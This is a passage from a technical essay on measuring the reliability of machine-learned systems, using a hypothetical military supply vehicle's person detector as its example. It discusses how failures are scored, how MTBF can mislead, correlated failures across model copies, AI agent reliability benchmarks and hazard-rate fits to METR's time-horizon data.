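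If the miss persists in every replay, the engineers check the training data next. They pull out every image of a crouching figure and ask new annotators to draw boxes without seeing the old ones. If many boxes are missing from the old labels, the labels were wrong, and if there are hardly any such images, the data have a gap. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on house cats and tigers that does badly with cougars, and they call this neither a design error nor a bug in the code.

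To test either explanation, the team can retrain with the corrected or added images and try the new version on crouching people photographed elsewhere, on other days. Separate photographs matter because developers who have few examples of a rare event often repeat them in the data, which makes the test sets much alike. The team should also train a comparison copy with the same number of unrelated new images, because retraining shifts results somewhat whatever the team adds.

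The engineers also need to know whether the camera captured enough detail to detect the soldier. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree, so a person 0.6 meters wide at a distance of 100 meters is only about 11 pixels across. If neither careful human viewers nor a different detector can find the soldier, the limit is probably in the sensor. The sensor is probably not the limit if a different detector succeeds with the same kind of data. In one simulated scene that Fu and colleagues ran, Baidu's Apollo software registered a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the vehicle's path. Autoware.Auto, a less capable system that also relied on laser ranging, detected the cyclist earlier.

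Sometimes human viewers can see the shape but disagree over whether it is a soldier or a tarpaulin. The scene is then ambiguous, and more training images of both may not help.

| Suspected cause | Can engineers locate it? | Possible fix | How to confirm the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing bug | Yes, in the code | Correct the code | Replay the saved images and see whether the box appears |
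| Wrong labels | Yes, in particular training images | Correct the labels and retrain | Compare the versions on new images of crouching people |
| Gap in training data | Partly; they can describe what is scarce but not where the gap ends | Add images and retrain | Same comparison, valid only for the kinds of scene it includes |
| Sensor limit | Yes, although nothing is broken | Better sensor, lower speed or restricted use | Measure the distance at which the vehicle detects a person |
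| Ambiguous scene | No | Lower the confidence threshold, or stop for anything unidentified | Measure misses and needless stops together |
| Unfamiliar input | Only for the input in hand | Slow down when a monitor flags a strange image, or restrict use | Try other strange inputs; the ones nobody thought of stay untested |
| Deliberate deception | Sometimes, if they recover the trick | Train against the trick or add a different kind of sensor | Let a team playing the adversary try again; the result may not outlast the adversary's next idea |

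These causes overlap. The soldier may have been both rare in the training data and only a few pixels wide, and Avižienis and colleagues note that system failures often have several faults behind them. If engineers stop at the first plausible cause, they may fix the labels and the vehicle may still miss the next soldier. The categories also depend on the design and on what people know. A thermal camera might make the ambiguous scene clear. An unfamiliar input becomes a gap in the training data once somebody can describe it and decides that the vehicle should handle it.

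A military supply vehicle's operating profile should include attempts to fool its detector, because an opponent in wartime has every reason to make them. A carmaker can leave such attacks to its security team. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from the road-vehicle standard, and for that reason *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian-braking system, does not discuss antagonistic attacks.

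### The case for calling it a fault anyway

An engineer could reasonably object that thin training data is a fault, and that calling it a "performance limitation" hides the fact that the work is unfinished. The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues supports this objection. It defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so a fault need not be a broken part or a proven cause. Faults in the taxonomy include omissions during development and deliberate decisions to save money that look like mistakes only after something has gone wrong. They also include faults in the specification, because a system can comply with its specification and still fail its users.

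The missed soldier fits this scheme well. Nobody collected images of crouching people in the rain, and the omission lay dormant in the detector until a soldier in a poncho activated it. The detector then drew no box around the soldier, and the vehicle kept going. A triggering condition in ISO 21448 is much the same as an activation pattern in the taxonomy.

American road-safety regulators also treat some problems as defects without identifying a technical cause. Koopman and Widen describe the recall of a driving automation system after at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles injured 15 people and killed one. The recall concerned a problem common to the crashes rather than one reproducible defect. The system neither stayed within its intended operating conditions nor did enough to keep drivers attentive.

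Much of the objection is right. Preprocessing bugs and wrong labels are faults on any definition, and a program that finds them behind some of its misses should correct them and record them as B-modes, the failure modes that get a fix. Calling a data gap a fault is also useful, because somebody then becomes responsible for closing it, and because saying there is no fault can become an excuse to stop looking.

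To use a mode-based growth model, engineers have to know where one failure mode ends and the next begins, and each mode must have a failure rate that stays constant until they fix it. Identifying a failure's cause and calling it a "fault" doesn't establish either condition.

The taxonomy was not meant to supply them. Its failure modes are ways a service can be wrong, for example in its content or its timing, and with or without a warning. Almost every missed person is wrong content without a warning, so nearly all misses would fall under one mode. Avižienis and colleagues also allow that independent faults can produce similar errors and that related faults can produce different ones, so two misses that look alike may have separate causes.

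Suppose the detector misses six people in 600 hours. Four are crouching, four appear at dusk and three wear ponchos, with some overlap. The engineers add images and retrain, and in the next 600 hours the detector misses two people, both in daylight. One is crouching without a poncho, and the other is standing and wearing a poncho.

If the failure mode is "crouching people," failures fell from four to one, for a fix effectiveness of 0.75. If it is "people in ponchos," they fell from three to one, for an effectiveness of 0.67. If it is "people at dusk," they fell from four to none, for an apparent effectiveness of 1. All three figures come from the same eight events, and the log provides no basis for choosing one grouping over the others. With the seal, by contrast, anyone could repeat the cold-chamber test and find the same boundary. A program could therefore raise its growth potential by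 choosing its failure categories after the fact.

The rates are just as hard to keep constant. The hourly rate at which the detector misses crouching people is the number it encounters per hour multiplied by the fraction it misses. If it encounters two in 100 hours and misses half, it fails once per 100 hours. On a route past an infantry training ground it might encounter six in that time, and the rate would triple without any change to the detector. A seal's failure rate also depends on conditions such as the weather, so the difference between the two is partly one of degree. But engineers can log the temperature and calculate a separate rate for cold hours. To do the same for a detector, they would need a complete list of the conditions that affect its failure rate.

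A fair compromise is to classify a detector miss as a B-mode only if the engineers wrote down, before the fix, which later misses would count as the same problem. This stops anyone from changing the boundary after seeing the results, though the boundary may still be wrong. Misses without such a definition can still count toward the total that Crow-AMSAA uses.

### How scoring rules can hide a limitation

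Programs write down failure definitions and scoring criteria because people disagree about individual events. Avižienis and colleagues write that failures can be "subjective and disputable." Written rules make the scoring more consistent, but they also determine which events the growth curve includes.

*Failure scoring Procedure*, a page from an Army howitzer specification, has the scorer answer a series of yes-or-no questions. The scorer doesn't count a failure if the malfunction came from not following the manuals, or from abuse, an accident or "unrealistic operating conditions." The scorer also doesn't count a reliability failure if the crew can fix the malfunction within five minutes, using the controls and the parts they carry. These rules are sensible for a howitzer, since a mechanism that jams for lack of maintenance, for example, is poor evidence of a bad design.

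The same questions could keep the missed soldier from being counted as a failure. If the safety operator pressed the stop button late, a scorer can blame the operator for not following procedures. If the operator pressed it promptly, a generous scorer can say the malfunction was remedied from the controls in well under five minutes. And if the test plan never mentioned ponchos at dusk, the conditions were arguably unrealistic. The scorer must also decide whether the malfunction could cause a critical or catastrophic hazard, but a "yes" only leads to the five-minute question, which can still exclude the event.

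Excluding one type of failure from the count can change the MTBF a lot. If three of the vehicle's first 12 failures were missed detections, excluding them would raise its MTBF from 50 hours to 67, as large a gain as the vehicle appeared to make after engineers changed the rubber in its brake seals.

People have long blamed the operator when a system fails. Koopman and Widen cite a driving automation system whose manufacturer says the driver is supposed to avoid collisions with stopped and crossing vehicles, while such crashes keep happening. Sparrow and colleagues consider an operator who overlooks a threat on a radar with automatic alerts, and list five possible reasons. Four are in the machine: the radar didn't detect the threat, the software misclassified it, the software determined that no alert was necessary, or it alerted the operator in the wrong way.

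Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analyse a hypothetical air traffic control assistant and reach much the same result. The assistant's advice is hard to understand in the time available, so the controller may start to ignore it or accept it blindly. They trace this to data at the edge of the system's operating range and to recommendations that change with small changes in the input. A scorer who attributed the event to the controller would close the entry without correcting either cause.

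Misses can also go uncounted because someone declares the conditions out of scope. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) reason that a system may not recognize an object absent from its training data, so such an object is beyond the intended operating environment. They also list a mismatch between training and operating conditions among the causes of failure, so they are not trying to excuse these misses. As a scoring rule, however, their definition would be circular, because misses on objects the developer left out of the training data would not count. A contractor could then reduce its chargeable failures by collecting fewer images.

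Limiting a vehicle's operating conditions is reasonable if someone can tell when the vehicle has left them. Larwood and colleagues warn that a system may have difficulty detecting the edge of its intended conditions, and that how to validate the definition of those conditions is still an open research question. Koopman and Widen argue that a system without a human driver has to enforce its own limits, for example by refusing to start a mission or by responding safely when conditions change without warning. On that view, a vehicle that drives on into weather it cannot handle has failed, even if that weather was outside its intended conditions.

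Scorers can guard against most of this with rules fixed before the test. The rules should define the operating limits by quantities that testers can measure without consulting the detector or its training data, such as light level, rainfall and speed. A miss should count as a failure whether or not the safety operator caught it, with the intervention recorded separately. The program should report how many events it excluded, and why, next to the number it charged. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) note that AI has no agreed definition of failure, and they likewise want the definition, the operating limits and the evidence stated together. Under such rules, the entry for the soldier would read "person missed at dusk in light rain, within limits, operator stopped the vehicle, failure charged, cause not located."

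## Choosing a measure when time between failures misleads

Scoring rules determine how many failures a test produced. Turning that count into a rate also requires choosing an exposure, the amount of use to divide the count by. For most defense hardware the exposure is operating hours, and the result is expressed as mean time between failures (MTBF).

Hours suit a wheel bearing. Each hour of driving wears its surfaces a little, so a bearing that has run for 1,000 hours has less life left than one that has run for 100. A detector with frozen weights doesn't wear. It can miss a person only when a person is there, and reliability engineers call such an occasion a demand. As with the misses of crouching people, the hourly failure rate is the product of two parts:

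failures per hour = demands per hour × average probability of failure per demand

A different route can change both parts, because it may bring harder demands as well as more of them.

Time between failures also misleads for ordinary software. *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing* (Roltsch, 2025) describes software's mean time between failures (MTBF) as the mean time between discoveries of latent defects. Discovery depends on the number of inputs and the load on the system. An automated test lasting 25 hours might process as many transactions as 5,000 hours of normal use, so the same failures would give an MTBF 200 times longer when counted in hours of normal use than in hours of testing.

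Hong and colleagues suggest counting use cycles for a whole AI system, calls to an algorithm, and miles driven by a self-driving car. A demand can also be a trip, a mission or a scenario. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, accept any of these if the statistical assumptions hold at that level, for example that one trip's outcome doesn't affect the next trip's. For the supply vehicle's detector, the natural unit is the encounter, meaning one approach to one person, because the scoring rules already count at most one failure per approach.

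Programs with an hourly requirement can convert it to a limit per request. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) derives the acceptable probability of a dangerous output from an hourly limit and the rate of requests. If a vehicle encounters 20 people an hour and may miss one per 1,000 hours, it may miss one person in 20,000. In a town where it encounters 100 people an hour, a detector that only just met this limit would miss someone every 200 hours.

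### One detector, 33 seconds or 50 hours between failures

Suppose a detector runs at 30 frames a second and misses 0.1 percent of frames. For simplicity, assume that one person is always in view and that a new person takes their place every three minutes, which makes 20 encounters an hour. Counted by frame, the detector fails once in 1,000 frames, or every 33 seconds.

A failure can instead be defined as an encounter in which the detector never finds the person. If misses are fully correlated within an encounter, the detector finds a given person in every frame or in none, and it misses one encounter in 1,000. At 20 encounters an hour, it fails every 50 hours on average. The detector misses the same number of frames under both definitions, but the MTBFs differ by a factor of 5,400, the number of frames in an encounter.

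If misses were instead independent from frame to frame, the detector would still miss a frame every 33 seconds on average, but it would almost never lose anyone for long. The chance of missing 30 given frames in a row, or one full second, would be 0.001 to the 30th power, which is 10^(−90). A frame miss rate of 0.1 percent can therefore describe either a detector that is practically harmless or one that completely misses a person every 50 hours.

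Real detectors are somewhere in between. Misses tend to persist, according to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), because detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Its example is a distant black car that absorbs a laser scanner's pulses. But some misses last only one frame, with good detections in the frames before and after. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) is about these misses.

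In the car-following experiments of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps between detections affected collision avoidance much more than the share of frames with a detection. Vehicles avoided more collisions as that share rose, but only until it reached about 75 percent, and a vehicle with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if its gaps were short enough.

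How long a gap in detection must last to count as a failure depends on the system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracking software loses a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) treats a miss as persistent if it fills at least 10 of 15 frames, about half a second of video. The supply vehicle's program would have to set its own limit from the vehicle's speed and braking distance, and write it into the scoring rules before testing.

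A wrong assumption about correlation can also make a requirement too weak. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety target allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. Treating the images as independent, Pai finds that the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4 percent of images and still meet the target, and sets the requirement at 10 percent. At that rate, Pai's formula gives about 0.5 missed signs per 10,000 operations. If the misses were fully correlated, the same network would miss 1,000 per 10,000, or 500 times the target.

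Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and assumes independence only to set the requirement. Engineers then have to verify the system on realistic image sequences, because a network can meet the per-image requirement and still miss one sign in ten.

### One system, an MTBF of 91 hours or 5

The difficulty of the demands can change an MTBF just as much. Take a system that fails once per 1,000 hours in familiar conditions and once per hour in unfamiliar ones. If it spends 1 percent of its time in unfamiliar conditions, its average failure rate is

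0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 failures per hour

and its MTBF is about 91 hours. If it spends 20 percent of its time there, the MTBF is about 5 hours, although nothing in the system has changed.

| Share of time in unfamiliar conditions | MTBF |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 hours |
| 0.5% | 167 hours |
| 1% | 91 hours |
| 5% | 20 hours |
| 20% | 5 hours |

The MTBF is most sensitive to the share of time spent in unfamiliar conditions at the top of the table, where a program would like to be. A planner who assumes that share is 0.5 percent when it is 1 percent will overestimate the MTBF by more than 80 percent, and few programs could measure the share precisely enough to tell the two values apart.

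The average also doesn't show where improvement would help. When the system spends 1 percent of its time in unfamiliar conditions, about 10 of every 11 failures happen there. Making the system ten times as reliable in familiar conditions would raise the MTBF only from 91 hours to 99.

An MTBF of 91 hours is also compatible with different mission success rates. If every 24-hour mission spends the same small share of its time in unfamiliar conditions, about 77 percent of missions finish without a failure. If one mission in 100 is entirely unfamiliar and the rest are entirely familiar, about 97 percent finish without a failure, but the unfamiliar mission is almost certain to fail. Someone deciding whether to send the vehicle on that mission needs to know the failure rate in unfamiliar conditions.

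### Failures that leave no record, and failures that matter more

When a bearing seizes, the vehicle stops and someone reports the failure. But if the detector misses a soldier on the track and the soldier steps off in time, the vehicle keeps going and the log shows an uneventful drive. Pai points out that a warning can be missing while the whole warning system is running normally, and corrects an earlier analysis that treated a missing warning as the same event as losing the system.

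If testers notice only one miss in five, the MTBF they calculate is five times too high. Training them to notice more misses will then make the detector appear to get worse. Nobody can tell from the failure log how many failures are missing from it, so people have to review a random sample of recordings, including some from drives on which nothing seemed to go wrong. This is slow, but reviewers can use the same sample to count encounters.

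MTBF also gives a needless stop the same weight as a missed person. Suppose engineers raise the detector's confidence threshold, and in each 1,000 hours the vehicle makes nine fewer needless stops but misses one more person. It has eight fewer failures, so its MTBF goes up. Roltsch recommends that the failure definition identify severity before testing begins, and uses a separate measure, mean time between critical failures.

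### Copies of one model fail together

Engineers often add a second component in case the first fails. If two pumps fail independently, each on one demand in 1,000, both fail on one demand in a million. This multiplication is wrong for two copies of a detector run on the same image. They give the same output, so if one copy misses one person in 1,000, the pair does too.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured this effect in AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps. The main experiment had 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and each agent's failures were identified by fixed rules rather than by a model. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the missions in which at least one failed.

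Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent works with what the first passes on. But giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the association, which suggests that the two copies also shared weaknesses. Using a different model from another vendor did not weaken it significantly further. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

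If two detectors each missed one person in 1,000, and 90 percent of the people missed by either were missed by both, they would both miss about 950 people in a million, rather than the one expected if they failed independently. This is only an illustration, because Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that such overlap figures depend on how often each agent fails.

Redundancy can still be worthwhile when failures are not independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write programs to the same specification for a missile interceptor, and ran the 48 that passed a screening test on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Majority voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures by about two thirds, from 387 per program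 to 131 per group. Independent failures at the same rates would have left fewer than one per group.

A fleet has the same problem on a larger scale. If each of 50 vehicles has a 2 percent chance of a detector failure on any given day, the fleet averages one failure a day. If the failures are independent, most days have none, one or two. If all the vehicles use the same detector and meet the same conditions, the fleet may have no failures for weeks and then 50 on one foggy morning. The MTBF is the same in both cases, even though a commander could work around one stopped vehicle but not 50.

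Seals can also fail together on a cold morning, but they don't all start to leak at exactly the same temperature because they differ slightly in age and manufacture. Copies of a frozen network have no such differences. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) works out the mathematics for fleets of AI agents that share a model. Adding agents averages out their separate risks but not the risk they share. Using different models helps, but the paper also proves that some shared risk can remain even when every agent runs a different model, if changes in the environment affect how all of them respond.

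For a program that depends on redundancy, the safest course is to test the components together and count how often they fail on the same demand. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the lowest reliability consistent with such measurements, without assuming that the components fail independently. For one chain of four agents, this guaranteed minimum was only 25 percent, and it rose to 41 percent when the calculation used more of the measured joint outcomes.

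### What to report instead, and what it costs

The most direct alternative to an MTBF is the share of demands that the system handles correctly, reported with a confidence interval. If the detector misses 2 people in 1,000 encounters, its success rate is 99.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 99.3 to 99.98 percent. The interval shows how imprecise an estimate based on only two failures is.

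To report this figure, testers have to count successes as well as failures, which means identifying every person the vehicle met, including those the detector missed. They also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, because a vehicle that passes the same sentry at the same gate a hundred times provides far less evidence than a hundred independent encounters would.

The measured failure rate also depends on the mix of encounters. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) adapts the probability of failure per demand to classifiers and ties it to the operating profile. Zhao and colleagues similarly define the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from actual use. Testers often choose hard scenarios, so analysts have to reweight the results to match actual use. Suppose the vehicle fails in 1 of 500 easy encounters and 50 of 500 hard ones. Its raw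 failure rate is 5.1 percent, but if only 2 percent of real encounters are hard, the rate in use is about 0.4 percent.

Reporting a separate failure rate for each condition lets readers do the weighting themselves. If the rate is one failure per 1,000 hours in familiar conditions and one per hour in unfamiliar ones, a unit that expects to spend 5 percent of its time in unfamiliar conditions can calculate an MTBF of about 20 hours. However, each rate rests on less data. A 1,000-hour test with 1 percent unfamiliar time includes only 10 unfamiliar hours, so the program may have to seek out such conditions. The program also needs a category for conditions that nobody listed in advance, and should report the failures in that category even if there are too few for a reliable rate.

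Severity-weighted rates combine minor and serious failures in one number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) weights rule violations by AI agents at 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. These weights could mislead a program that applied them to the supply vehicle. If a needless stop counted as 0.25 and a missed person as 1, a version with 40 needless stops and one missed person per 1,000 hours would score 11, while a version with 10 needless stops and five missed people would score 7.5 and look better. No set of weights is neutral, so it is safer to publish the count for each severity level first and any weighted total second.

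Some systems also give different results when they repeat the same task, so a program can measure their consistency across runs. *FIRE* (2026), which studies how to make AI agents more reliable, runs each task twice and distinguishes the average success rate from the share of tasks that succeed at least once and the share that succeed both times. If an agent has an independent 80 percent chance of success on each attempt, it succeeds at least once on 96 percent of tasks but both times on only 64 percent. The 64 percent figure matters more to a user who depends on the agent every day.

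This measure is less useful for a frozen detector, which gives almost the same output whenever testers replay an image. Testers can instead repeat the vehicle's approach, keeping the same person in the same place but slightly changing the vehicle's path or the light. Either way, five runs per task take five times as much testing as one.

### A test of AI agents' reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made one of the most detailed attempts to measure reliability separately from average success. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

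Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness set to zero wherever the user could control it. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. They asked the agents how confident they were in their answers and used a language model to judge whether the agents had broken rules. They calculated twelve metrics from the results, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

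One measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, because the outcome is the same every time. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task without five identical outcomes, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Its developers corrected this after four readers pointed it out.

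Reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat their successes, and they tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. They handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

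In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1. The two scales are not directly comparable, so the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the researchers built the reliability score. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable overall, which suggests that accuracy and reliability are closely connected in practice. But the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than several agents that succeed three or four times as often, presumably because it fails the same tasks every time.

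The researchers also acknowledge that they used only one agent program to run the models on each set of tasks, relied on a language model to judge safety, and chose the metrics subjectively. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

They also explain why they did not calculate an MTBF. An agent can reach the right result by unsafe means, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It has no fixed operating profile because it may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Its operating conditions also change as the software around it changes. They describe their metrics as a first step toward formal definitions of failure, operating profile and operating conditions, not as a substitute for them, and note that software reliability engineering also began with simple defect counts. A military program shouldn't need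 to wait for the field to agree, since it can define failures and operating limits for its own system much more narrowly than the maker of a general assistant can.

### Where MTBF still works

MTBF remains the right measure for much of the supply vehicle. Its bearings, seals and pumps wear with use, and maintenance crews need to know how many will fail in a month. If 40 vehicles each drive 100 hours a month and a pump has an MTBF of 200 hours, the depot needs about 20 pumps a month. An average is enough because the crews don't need to know which vehicle will fail or on which day.

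The same is true of availability, the share of time that a system is ready for use, which is

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + average repair time)

A vehicle that runs for 90 hours between breakdowns and takes 10 hours to repair is available 90 percent of the time. A missed detection belongs in this calculation only if it takes the vehicle out of service. A vehicle that fails to detect a soldier usually needs no spare part or mechanic, so counting the miss as a breakdown would lead the depot to order parts it doesn't need.

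MTBF also suits failures of the whole system, such as mission aborts. An aborted supply run leaves a commander without supplies whether a brake or a detector stopped the vehicle, and aborts are hard to overlook. The National Research Council considered MTBF and success probability reasonable for stating requirements, because programs have to write requirements long before testing and need a simple measure. It thought both measures would very often suit the results of short tests too.

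But mean time between aborts still depends on the operating profile, and if the detector causes many of the aborts, a figure measured in one region may be badly wrong in another. A program can reduce this risk by reporting mechanical aborts separately from those the detector caused, and by giving the number of encounters as well as the hours. A planner can then adjust the rate of detector-caused aborts for a busier or less familiar route and keep the hourly rate of mechanical aborts unchanged, at least where the terrain and weather are similar.

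## Checking whether the failure rate is constant

Planners usually want to use the MTBF to calculate other things, such as the chance that the supply vehicle will finish a 24-hour mission. If the failure rate is constant, they can calculate this chance from the MTBF alone, for a mission of any length. Otherwise, they also need to know how the rate changes during the mission. They generally assume a constant rate, which the National Research Council counts among the standard assumptions of defense reliability analysis.

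Suppose a vehicle starts every mission in the same condition and runs for an average of 100 hours before it fails. If the failure rate is constant, the vehicle finishes 79 percent of its 24-hour missions. If the rate rises in proportion to running time, it finishes 96 percent. If the rate starts high and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of running time, it finishes 50 percent.

All three figures come from the Weibull curve, which reliability engineers often use when they don't want to assume a constant rate. It gives the chance of running for t hours without a failure as

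S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the time scale and k, the shape, sets how the rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.

Roltsch (2024), in *The Robust Classical MTBF Test*, defends the constant-rate assumption for acceptance tests of new, repairable hardware. The article's example is a system with a required MTBF of 100 hours, a target of 200 hours and a life of 60,000 hours, whose failure rate grows as a power of its age. Wear increases the buyer's risk of accepting a system that falls short only when the shape parameter is between 1.063 and 1.104. A system that wears more slowly still meets the requirement over its lifetime, and one that wears faster has a chance of passing below the 20 percent risk that the buyer had already accepted.

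This defense covers gradual wear, which doesn't happen to a frozen detector. Roltsch also notes that software becomes a new configuration after every fix. A retrained detector is also a new configuration, so analysts shouldn't fit one constant rate to the versions before and after retraining.

### Hazard within a mission, intensity across a program

"The failure rate is falling" can refer to either the hazard rate or the failure intensity. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment of a single mission, given no failure so far. The failure intensity, which Crow-AMSAA tracks, changes over a whole test program. The NIST engineering handbook page *Repairable systems, non-repairable populations and lifetime distribution models* reserves "hazard rate" for the first failures of items that are not repaired, and uses a separate term for systems that return to service. As early as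 1969, Krohn's *Hazard Versus Renewal Rate of Electronic Items* noted that engineers confused the two, because their conventional uses of the bathtub curve, which is high at both ends and flat in the middle, implied both quantities.

Suppose the supply vehicle's brakes heat up during a ten-hour mission, and its hazard rate climbs steadily from 0.01 to 0.03 failures per hour. Engineers improve the cooling, and the hazard rate now climbs from 0.005 to 0.015. The failure intensity has halved, from about 0.02 to 0.01 per hour, so the growth curve correctly shows an improvement. But the curve doesn't show that the hazard rate still triples during each mission, which a commander needs to know before sending the vehicle out for 20 hours.

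The Crow-AMSAA model and the Weibull curve are easy to confuse because both use a power of time. In Crow-AMSAA, a β below 1 suggests that the system is improving from week to week, whereas a Weibull k below 1 means that a mission that has already lasted five hours is less likely to fail in its next minute than one that has just begun.

### A half-life for AI agents

The most detailed public evidence on whether a learned system has a constant hazard comes from AI agents doing software tasks. METR, a research nonprofit, tests agents on tasks that would take a skilled person from seconds to more than 20 hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR measures these times by having engineers, typically about four per task, work against the clock and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29 percent of the 228 tasks, METR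 had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's success rate against human time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

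Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50 percent horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. One possible reason is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that gets any of them wrong rarely recovers.

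If the hazard is constant, the 80 percent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon should have been about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord drew the exponential curves over METR's charts without formally comparing fit, and presented the result as suggestive.

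Human performance did not fit a constant hazard as well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they were still above 20 percent. Perhaps people are better at catching their own mistakes. Another possible explanation, also from Ord, is that the chart combined people of differing ability.

### The case for a falling hazard

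In January, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model tested. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had about 0.37. Hamilton concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and that this effect is stronger in people. Ord accepted the conclusion in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The Weibull curve has an extra parameter, so it was bound to fit at least as well as the exponential, but Ord was convinced by the fact that every model's shape parameter was below 1.

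The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour would succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks that take a human 52 seconds. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, it would reach that success rate only on tasks that take a human about three seconds.

The data give little reason to prefer one curve over the other. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's logistic curve fitted another seven better. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested many curves on held-out tasks, and the Weibull and logistic curves predicted the results about equally well. Yet Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain."

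Hamilton also warned that human time and difficulty are almost the same thing in these data. METR doesn't record when in a task an agent goes wrong. It compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and the survival analysis treats the long tasks as if they were short tasks that had kept going.

### How mixed tasks imitate improvement

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks. Its hazard is a constant 1 failure per hour of human time on half of them and a constant 0.1 on the other half.

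| Hours of human time | Hard tasks still going | Easy tasks still going | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 184 | 452 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 68 | 409 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 3 | 303 | 0.11 |

The pooled hazard starts at the average of the two rates and falls to 0.23 after two hours, although the agent has not become more reliable on any task. Most of the hard tasks have failed by then, so they make up only 14 percent of the tasks still running. An analyst who saw only the last column could easily conclude that the agent gets better as it works.

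Reliability engineers have known about this effect for decades. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, reprinted from 1963) analyzes air conditioning failures in a fleet of jets. The pooled failure rate seemed to fall, but each airplane's rate was constant, and the rates differed between airplanes. Pooling can even hide wear. *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates* (Gurland and Sethuraman, 1994) describes a mixture in which 70 percent of the items had a failure rate that rose with age and 30 percent had a constant rate. The pooled rate began to fall while about half of the wearing items were still working.

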